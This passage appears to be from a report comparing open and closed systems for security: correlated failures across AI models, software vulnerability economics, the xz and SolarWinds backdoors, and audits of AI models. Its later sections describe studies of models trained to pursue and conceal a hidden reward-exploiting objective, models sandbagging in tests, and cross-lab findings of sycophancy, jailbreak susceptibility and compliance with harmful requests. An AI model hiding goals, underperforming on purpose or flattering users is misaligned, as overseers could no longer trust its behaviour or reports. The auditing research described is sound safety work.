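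Other tests found less overlap in errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of eight other models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90. An earlier forecasting test, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found a correlation of 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Overlap depends on the task and the version of each model.

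Some of the overlap may also come from the tests. In one of the six science questions, all four models gave the energy per mole of a substance, while the official answer gave it per gram. Models that interpret an unclear question in the same reasonable way look as if they share a flaw. This problem gets worse as models improve, because unclear questions and faulty answer keys then account for more of the remaining errors. It could partly explain why more capable models are more similar, but probably not fully, since the shared geometric error in the missile program was a real mistake.

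### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models largely on the same public text, use similar designs and refine the results with similar methods. Changing one of these may not be enough to make the models fail independently. Goel and colleagues found signs that even models with the unusual Mamba design would not add much variety.

Distillation increases the number of capable developers but also makes their models more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models distilled from the same teacher share more weaknesses, so an attacker needs fewer different tricks to defeat most of them.

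Shared weaknesses of this kind matter less for detecting sabotage, because a rival's model usually won't have the same secret loyalty as the corrupted model. The rival's model is a less reliable check if it learned from the corrupted one.

Shared hardware could also make developers fail together. A blogger writing as prue warns in *AI in Government* (2025) that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so one flaw in the chips' built-in software could disrupt several suppliers at once. According to the post, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Department of Defense required that at least two factories be able to make its critical electronic parts. AI labs already have some variety in their chips. Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses those as well as Amazon's and Nvidia's. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips that Google, Amazon and Nvidia design.

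A flaw in the chips' software could stop models that are already running. Losing TSMC's factories would hold back every lab that needed new chips, but models already running would keep working. Cloud computing can fail much faster than the chip supply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers both to AI labs and to the labs' customers. If a bank runs its main model and its backup in the same company's data centres, one outage can stop both, even though different labs trained them.

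### What real independence would take

A buyer cannot tell from brand names whether two models will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls for measuring how much the two models' failures overlap, and measuring again whenever either model changes. The choice of models matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models using patterns in the text they produce. The most different pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more overlap than chance would explain.

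Easy ways of adding variety work less well for AI than Birman and Schneider hoped they would for ordinary software. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing a model's instructions had almost no effect on which tests its programs failed. Hossain and colleagues trained the same model twice from different random starting points, and the second copy added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would have.

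Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier ones produced much more variety, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. The majority answer of all eleven was correct in 91.5 percent of cases, slightly less than the 93.3 percent that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves. A model that makes different mistakes from the others is a useful check only if it is also good enough at the task.

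Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. The same problem applies to a claim that three labs would all fail together only once in a thousand years, because a few years without a joint failure would be almost no evidence for it. Engineers have to look for shared causes directly and remove the ones they find.

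| Shared cause | What could fail together | What would separate the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Access to several models | A spare with another cloud company or on the user's own computers |
| Chips and their software | The running of several models | A spare that runs on another designer's chips |
| Training data and methods | Answers to the same difficult questions | Models chosen for low overlap in errors, or a check by people or ordinary software |
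| A common teacher model | Resistance to the same attacks | A spare whose developer did not train it on the main model's outputs |
| One government | Access to new models | A supplier in another country, or weights the user already holds |

Few spare models would meet all five conditions, but not every user needs all five. A bank that wants to keep running through an outage can focus on finding a spare that uses a different cloud and different chips, even if it occasionally makes the same errors as the main model. For a lab that uses one model to look for dangerous behaviour in another, it matters more that the two make different errors than that they run on separate infrastructure.

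### A second supplier in China

Many American companies have already added an AI supplier that the US government doesn't control. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt.

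The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. If that estimate is right, many of these firms have built products around a particular model and can't easily replace it, even though anyone can download a different open-weight one. Companies in 2003 had built their products around Windows in much the same way. Even a firm that has the weights depends on the developer to release better versions and to be honest about how it trained the model.

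The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban would protect those users from a flaw a Chinese developer had hidden in its weights, but it would also leave them with fewer suppliers, most of them subject to US government orders. Strong American open models would ease that problem, but for now the best open models are Chinese.

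Chinese models may also be less independent than their origin suggests. If Chinese labs have caught up partly by distilling American models, as Amodei believes, their models may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. An American company with a Chinese model as a backup could keep working if Washington ordered its main model shut down, but an attack that works on the main model might also work on the backup.

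## Do more eyes make software safer?

Publishing a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, helps both people who want to repair its flaws and people who want to exploit them. Two decades of research on ordinary software do not show that the repairers generally gain more, or that secrecy is safer. Safety seems to depend more on how many skilled people actually look for flaws and how soon someone fixes what they find. Those who favour open AI models often cite open-source software as a precedent, assuming that publication helps repairers more than attackers.

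### Kerckhoffs and the many eyes

The case for openness is older than computers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy knows how their cipher works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need protection. An army that loses a cipher machine can then issue new keys and keep using the same design.

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a designer should rely on for security, and it does not imply that publishing a design makes it safer. Most safeguards on AI models would fail Kerckhoffs's test, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A closed lab's weights are therefore more like the key than the design, except that a lab cannot replace stolen weights as easily as an army can change its keys.

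The programmer Eric Raymond made a stronger claim for openness in the 1990s: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people examine a program, each bug will look obvious to at least one of them. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes Elias Levy's sceptical reply: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

### Why hiding the code may change nothing

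In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, showed mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under standard assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He later expanded this work in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

The argument starts with a program that has many bugs. Testers try it with random inputs, and bug i causes a failure in a fraction Eᵢ of the tests. The chance that nobody has found this bug after t tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Each bug adds its own failure rate, multiplied by the chance that it is still there, to the failure rate of the whole program:

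E(t) = Σ Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt)

(The main text of Anderson's paper leaves out the first Eᵢ, which would give the number of surviving bugs instead of the failures they cause. The appendix has the full form.)

Testers soon find the bugs that cause frequent failures, while extremely rare bugs hardly affect the total. Most failures at any time therefore come from bugs that appear about once in t tests. Anderson's appendix shows that in a well-tested program, the number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. There are about as many bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as bugs that appear once in 10,000 to 100,000. With K/ε as the density of bugs, the sum becomes an integral that is easy to solve:

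E(t) ≈ ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K is lower if the code was better at the start. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. If K is about 1, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Each Eᵢ becomes Eᵢ/λ. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If the defenders did all their testing with the source code and only the attackers have to work without it, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt), so hiding the code helps. But if the defenders also had to test without it, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it:

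Σ (Eᵢ/λ) × e^(−Eᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

λ cancels out because closing the source slows defenders and attackers by the same factor. For example, if λ is 4 and K is 1, defenders who spend 10,000 hours testing a closed program accomplish as much as they would in 2,500 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would then need about 2,500 hours to find a bug. An attacker without it would need four times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as if the code had been open to everyone all along.

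One objection is that a closed developer's staff can read the code while attackers cannot. Anderson replies that outsiders soon do far more of the testing. If 50 employees test with the source code and 20,000 customers test without it for the same number of hours each, the customers contribute four times as much, even if having the source makes testing 100 times as effective (λ = 100). This reply is weaker if the developer does most of the useful testing itself, perhaps with AI bug-finding tools, because it could then keep much of the advantage of secrecy.

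### Where the balance tips

The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions. The theorem is useful because it implies that any real difference between open and closed systems must come from a condition that does not hold.

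Repairs are rarely immediate. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off updates that might break something. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4 percent still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. During such a delay, attackers can exploit a publicly known flaw that users have no patch for.

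Closed vendors can also keep a flaw secret and leave it unfixed. Anderson's group dealt with several that released a fix only when forced to by pressure such as television coverage. The group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the entire time arguing over which department was to blame. This is harder for an open project to do, because outsiders can see the flaw and write the fix themselves.

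Bugs are not independent either, since finding one often leads to others of the same kind. The processors that protect PINs at cash machines had been in use for some 20 years, with little attention from outside the payment industry, when researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the discovery of these flaws, but it had also kept away people who might have reported them earlier.

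When somebody publishes a new type of attack, open code can briefly help attackers more than closed code does. They can search the Linux source to see whether the attack would work, whereas on Windows they have to build and run experiments. They can also see which parts of the source are new, and most bugs are in new code.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much testing a program receives. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If all users were equally good testers and the code had started out equally good, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson infers that Linux had better code, more effective testers or both. Programmers may take more care when they expect strangers to read their work, and Linux users may be more likely to report a crash instead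 of just restarting the computer.

But volunteers mostly fix what irritates them. Few will spend months checking the software that connects Linux to a smart-card reader, while a hostile government might pay people to do that. Volunteers may also leave the work to one another, as in Varian's model.

### A million rare bugs

Anderson gives an example in which attackers have the advantage whether the code is open or closed. A program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Testing will therefore reveal a bug about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a way in. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 of the million bugs, so the chance of having found the attacker's bug is about 0.1 percent.

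Much more work by the defender would barely help. After a billion hours, about 37 percent of the bugs would remain, and an attacker could still find one in about 2,700 hours. If publishing the code made everyone four times faster, the attacker would need 250 hours, and the defender's million hours would have a 0.4 percent chance of removing the bug the attacker found. Both sides would work faster, but the defender would still have to find nearly all the bugs to stop an attacker who needs only one.

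Anderson calls this an extreme case, and in real programs some bugs are much easier to find than others. Defenders can also use tools that block an entire type of attack, which is better than removing bugs one at a time. Some of these tools protect against the memory errors behind most of the operating-system flaws reported at the time. These tools work even against bugs that nobody has found.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

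Each repair leaves attackers noticeably fewer flaws to find when a program has few to begin with. But if its flaws are practically endless, more reviewers will mainly produce more announcements of flaws, which attackers can use against anyone who is slow to update.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), security consultant Eric Rescorla looked for signs that repairs were using up the supply of undiscovered flaws in software. He used a US government vulnerability database, as it stood in May 2003, to count the flaws reported in each quarter after the release of two closed-source programs (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open-source ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). If the supply were shrinking, the counts should have fallen, but his regressions showed no significant decline for any of the four.

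Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a released program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. All 1,391 flaws combined also showed a decline, but he thought it was exaggerated because the data covered too few years to include many old flaws. Even this estimate implied that finding half the flaws took about two and a half years.

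From this, Rescorla drew a conclusion that many security researchers disliked. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Let p be the chance that an attacker would later find it independently, C_priv the damage from attackers who exploit it in secret, and C_pub the damage once everyone knows about it. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

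If secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as public ones, finding and announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only when the chance that someone else would find it is above 83 percent. With a nearly endless supply of flaws, that chance is tiny, so Rescorla suggested putting less effort into finding flaws and more into installing fixes and recovering from attacks. The calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without announcing it. He thought closed vendors might do this by including the fix in a routine update, but that open projects generally could not. Even with closed software, attackers may work out what an update repaired.

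The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. When a reader objected that others tended to find the same bugs he did, Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. According to Schryen, the computer security researcher Andy Ozment later found that people looking for flaws in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, did tend to rediscover the same ones. This overlap strengthens the case for disclosure, because an attacker is more likely to find whatever a defender has just found.

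Ozment also tested the claim that the supply of flaws does not shrink, in *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study with Schechter that followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. OpenBSD's developers were known for taking security seriously, so if repairs made no difference there, they probably made none elsewhere. Rescorla's database often omitted older versions that had a flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's source code and change history to find when each flaw was introduced.

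Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the data suggested that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end. So the supply of old flaws does shrink, at least in carefully maintained software, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws reported during the study. The study could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the drop may reflect waning interest.

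In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the web browser Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both programs, but newly written code was not reliably safer than older code. OpenBSD may also be unusual, since XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall in security bugs across a large set of projects, although individual projects can have strong trends in either direction.

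OpenBSD and Firefox are both open source, but Firefox has far more developers and pays outsiders who report flaws. In each program's first nine years, the average vulnerability lasted 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD, which fits Raymond's claim. But Firefox also had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code for most of that time. Shi and colleagues credit OpenBSD's lower figure to its security features and a line-by-line review of the whole system. They add that Firefox attracts more people looking for flaws, which raises the number found. A high count can therefore reflect poor code, close scrutiny or both.

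Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, also found that in two of the three open-source projects they examined, the number of security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

### How long flaws last in open code

Serious flaws last for years even in widely used open-source programs. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 open-source projects. Vulnerabilities lasted four years on average before someone found and fixed them, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Openness does not explain the difference, because anyone could read the code of both. Staffing might, since Google employs many people to work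 on Chromium and OpenSSL long had very few.

Linux has one of the largest communities of any open project, yet security flaws in its kernel, the core of the system, lasted about five years, according to codeblog (2016). The 34 flaws rated "high", the second most serious grade, lasted 6.4 years on average. Automated tools have not clearly solved the problem either. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs, did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of the memory errors they are good at finding. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities in open-source packages are lasting longer, even though the packages' communities have probably become more active.

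These figures contradict the idea that public code quickly becomes safe. They don't show that public code is worse than closed code, because outsiders can rarely measure how long a flaw has been in a closed program. Researchers need the code's full change history to date a flaw, and vendors of closed software seldom share it.

### Open and closed products side by side

Reported flaws and missing patches are easier to compare. Schryen matched eight open packages with nine closed ones that did similar jobs, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and OpenOffice with Microsoft Office. Reports arrived at a roughly steady rate for 12 of the 17 packages, with no clear difference between the open and closed groups. That steady rate fits Rescorla's finding better than Ozment and Schechter's.

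| Measure | Open packages | Closed packages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical severity of a flaw (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |
| Range of that last share between packages | 5% to 26% | 4% to 66% |

The medians all favour open software, but the differences in severity were not statistically significant. Because the sample had only 17 packages, this is weak evidence that open and closed software are equally safe. The difference in highly severe flaws narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06), and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

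The share of known flaws left without a patch varied much more within the open and closed groups than between them. Microsoft left 4 percent of the known flaws in Office 2003 without a patch, but 66 percent of those in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concludes that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open, and that buyers and governments should give vendors stronger financial reasons to fix flaws. Still, no open package did as badly as the worst closed ones. An open project's users may be able to patch a flaw that the original developers ignore.

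### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the most famous flaw in open code, was an accident. At the end of 2011, OpenSSL accepted a volunteer's feature that failed to check the length of certain messages. Anyone could use the mistake to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the keys that protected its traffic. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012, and hundreds of thousands of websites came to use it. The flaw became public in April 2014.

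Anyone could have found the Heartbleed bug by reading OpenSSL's code, but hardly anyone was reading it. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although banks and large technology companies depended on it. The bug lasted two years, well below the seven-year average for flaws in OpenSSL.

Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed separately, within days of each other, after the flaw had gone unreported for two years. Such close timing would be unlikely if people found bugs in random order. This is only one case, but it suggests that a flaw can become much easier to find when experts focus on one part of a program.

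After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received more money and attention. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled, people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and the code had become simpler. The study warns that a low number of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking, as was true of OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Outsiders could help because the code was open, but openness alone had not given them a reason to.

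### Two planted backdoors

Anderson's model covers accidental bugs that attackers and defenders both have to search for. An attacker who plants a backdoor already knows where it is, so hiding the code slows only the defenders. This argument for openness would apply equally to a secret loyalty that an insider had trained into an AI model. But many open-source projects accept work from strangers, which gives attackers a way to plant backdoors. A project can avoid that risk by publishing its code without accepting outside contributions.

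A trusted contributor put a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. Using the name Jia Tan, the contributor began sending in useful work in 2021 and gradually won the confidence of the overworked volunteer who ran the project. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing the backdoor, which could have let its creator take over many Linux servers. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

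Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the xz backdoor on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was producing odd warnings. He traced both problems to xz. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

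Reading the main source code would probably not have revealed the malicious code. Most of it was in two scrambled files that looked like test data, as a message reposted by Patrakov (2024) shows. Another part was only in the packaged release, not in the public record of the code. Anyone could have compared the two, but packaged releases often contain extra files, so a difference would not have seemed suspicious.

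SolarWinds, an American company, sold closed software called Orion that large organizations used to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into the company in 2019. They altered the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program so that it added a backdoor each time. SolarWinds signed the compromised program and sent it to customers as a normal update from March 2020. Up to 18,000 organizations installed it, and the hackers used the backdoor to break further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US government agencies.

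The security company FireEye, a customer, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. One early clue was that somebody had registered a new phone to an employee's account. FireEye's analysts did not have Orion's source code, so they had to take apart the compiled version to find the cause.

| Case | Code | Origin of the flaw | Time in released versions | Who found it |
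|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Open | Accident | About two years | Google and Codenomicon, separately |
| xz Utils | Open | Planted by a trusted contributor | Five weeks | A user who noticed odd behaviour |
| SolarWinds | Closed | Planted by outside hackers | Almost nine months | A customer investigating its own break-in |

The xz backdoor was discovered nearly eight times faster than the other one, but this is weak evidence that openness helped. If openness made no difference and both backdoors had the same constant chance of discovery each day, one would still last at least that many times as long as the other in about 23 percent of such pairs. Luck also played a large part. If the xz backdoor had not slowed down logins, Freund might never have looked for it, and it could have spread to millions of servers.

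The intruders' methods also differed. The SolarWinds hackers chose a few victims and kept the backdoor inactive elsewhere, which made it harder to notice. The comparison also leaves out undiscovered backdoors, and there is no way to know whether open or closed software has more of them.

A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Heartbleed shows that public code can contain a simple, dangerous mistake for years, and SolarWinds shows that keeping code secret does not keep out a capable intruder. Freund and FireEye both made their discoveries by investigating something odd on computers they controlled, where they could run the suspect program, measure it and take it apart. A customer who uses a closed AI model over the internet cannot examine it this way.

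## Do independent teams find flaws in AI models faster?

Independent teams find flaws in AI models, but their access to the model and their search methods seem to matter more than the number of teams. It is harder to say whether they find flaws faster, because the main experiments record whether auditors found a planted flaw within a time limit, and none compares how quickly people find flaws in open and closed models.

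### Why weights are harder to read than code

Freund and FireEye each traced a backdoor by taking apart a program on a computer they controlled. Someone who has an AI model's weights can do much the same. They can run the model as often as they like, record what happens inside it and change some of the weights to see how its answers change. But they cannot read the weights the way they could read source code, which programmers write for other programmers to understand. The weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to help with bombs".

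A model's flaw is also usually a tendency. Heartbleed was a single missing check, and any programmer who looked at the right line could confirm it. A model that flatters people does so only in some conversations, so a tester has to collect many answers, decide what counts as flattery and estimate how often it happens. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random conversations has a 37 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

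Testing on that scale takes computing power as well as access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) mostly covers open models small enough to run on one specialised chip or a small cluster, which a university can afford. Far fewer groups can run Kimi K3, which needs 64 chips or more, so fewer people can study the internals of open models as those models approach the frontier.

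People who say that many teams make AI safer may mean any of three groups. Most outside testers send requests to a closed model and study its answers, which researchers call black-box testing. Some outsiders have white-box access and can also examine the model's weights and internals, because the developer has published them or given the outsiders permission to inspect them. Rival developers usually have only black-box access to one another's models, but they bring their own tests and long experience with similar models.

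### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Developers often train a model by having a second one, called a reward model, score its answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents about quirks in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model began to exploit other quirks described only in the documents. They also trained it to hide its objective of exploiting these quirks.

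Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

This is the most direct evidence that deep access helps, but it doesn't show that weights alone would have been enough, because the successful teams also had the data, which included the documents that described the quirks. Only one team lacked both, and it might have failed for other reasons.

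None of the eight open model families that Miller and colleagues examined came with its training data. The three successful teams were therefore more like auditors given inside access by a lab than members of the public who had downloaded a model.

The experiment also included no sound model that the teams could wrongly flag as flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that difficulty in an exercise led by Britain's AISI. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in tests to seem less capable. The other three were not, but could have odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

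A second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals. It judged only one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. It flagged all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, and the team caught the one it had missed. But this training sometimes improved normal models too, and the team still misjudged three of the five.

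The exercise involved one team and five models, too few to give a reliable success rate. But it shows that white-box access may not be enough when someone has tried hard to fool the auditors, and that letting auditors train a model can reveal things they would not find by only observing it.

False alarms also increase with the number of teams. If each of eight independent teams has a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound model, the chance that at least one does so is 57 percent. Somebody then has to work out which reports are true, and if the model is closed, the developer may be the only one who can.

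### Do more teams find different flaws?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing methods on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

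An auditor that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent without access to the weights. Tools that examined a model's internals were less useful. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but on the models with the strongest training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chatting alone.

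The two experiments gave auditors different resources, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from Marks and colleagues. No auditor in AuditBench had the training data. The auditor was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes followed misleading signals from the audited model's internals or failed to understand useful ones. Human experts might have done better with the same tools.

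Some of the "black-box" tools also did things an ordinary customer can't. The best one had the models continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and another made them begin an answer with words the auditor had chosen. Many closed models' interfaces don't allow this, but a lab could offer these options to approved testers and still keep its weights private.

Auditors with different tools were better at finding different flaws. The auditor that could only chat found a model's hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Another auditor, which could also read conversations collected by the automated testing tool Petri, did worse overall. It found the concern for animals in only 37 attempts, but the deference in 41.

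One attempt with Petri's conversations therefore had a 64 percent chance of finding the deference. Three independent attempts by chat alone would have had about a 60 percent chance (1 − (47/64)³). Adding a team with a new method can help more than adding two teams that repeat the old one. Similar training and shared tools would also make human teams' findings overlap, much as people searching OpenBSD for flaws kept finding the same ones.

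### Rivals as testers

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models through paid developer APIs, with some external safety filters relaxed. They published their results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. Two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including for help planning terrorist attacks. A simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, including Anthropic's own models. In some long conversations, models began to encourage users who seemed delusional.

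OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

Each lab reported some results favorable to the other. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and OpenAI gave Claude the best score on one of its tests of conflicting instructions. But much of what they found was not new. OpenAI reported that most of the problems Anthropic had identified matched its existing research priorities. Although a company has an obvious reason to say this, it is believable here because OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Anthropic's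 less common tests, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, produced more new information.

Rivals are also at a disadvantage when testing unfamiliar models. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it ran most of its tests in a set-up built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of the conversations, almost certainly because of that set-up. All the models were already public, so the exercise could not have kept a dangerous one from reaching customers.

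The arrangement was also fragile. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding replacement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reported that each would test the other's commercial models through the usual interface and promise not to keep the data. On those terms, neither would see the other's weights or unreleased models, where customers would find a secret loyalty hardest to notice.

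Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of safety testing, because they take a lot of organising. They think it may be easier to publish the tests so that any developer or outsider can run them, which Anthropic has done with Petri. An outsider can then use a leading lab's methods on a rival's closed model without either lab's help, though only as far as the public interface allows.

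### Does competition encourage disclosure?

Competition seems to make labs more willing to promise openness and more careful about what they reveal. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, because neither wanted to look less safe than the other. But a lab that publishes a flaw gives its rivals something to use against it, and publishing a useful safety technique may reveal how the lab trains its models. Bowman and colleagues say that much of the research on testing models' behaviour takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all.

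Labs may also stay silent because they fear competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing could catch blind spots unique to one lab, and that sharing accident reports would stop other labs from repeating the accidents. But American regulators might treat some agreements between competitors as illegal collusion, and even an unfounded fear of this can deter labs from cooperating. Felstead wants the government to issue guidance or create a legal exemption for safety work.

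A single national project would have no competitors to hide its work from, but the secrecy it needed to guard against foreign spies would also keep out most outside testers.

### What researchers do with open weights

Miller and colleagues reviewed more than 500 papers published from 2019 to 2024 to study how scientists use open models. They found 258 that needed access to a model's weights, though that count includes a few papers more than once. About two thirds of these papers involved fine-tuning a model, and 27 percent involved examining its internals. In one study, researchers changed individual layers of a model and found that even a small edit could make the model give harmful answers about biotechnology or finance. In a separate sample of 137 papers that used closed models, the researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies.

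*Modelpedia* (2026) found a similar divide with a different method. It used AI to extract 1,026 findings about models from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Most findings came from measuring and comparing models without changing their internals, which reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. The findings that did come from changing a model's internals relied mostly on open models.

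Neither study separates safety research from other research. Miller and colleagues also chose papers that needed model weights, so their figures can't show what share of all research depends on weights. The two studies do establish that people outside the labs have used open models for most of their work on the internals of language models. If every developer had kept its weights private, only the labs and their chosen partners could have done that work.

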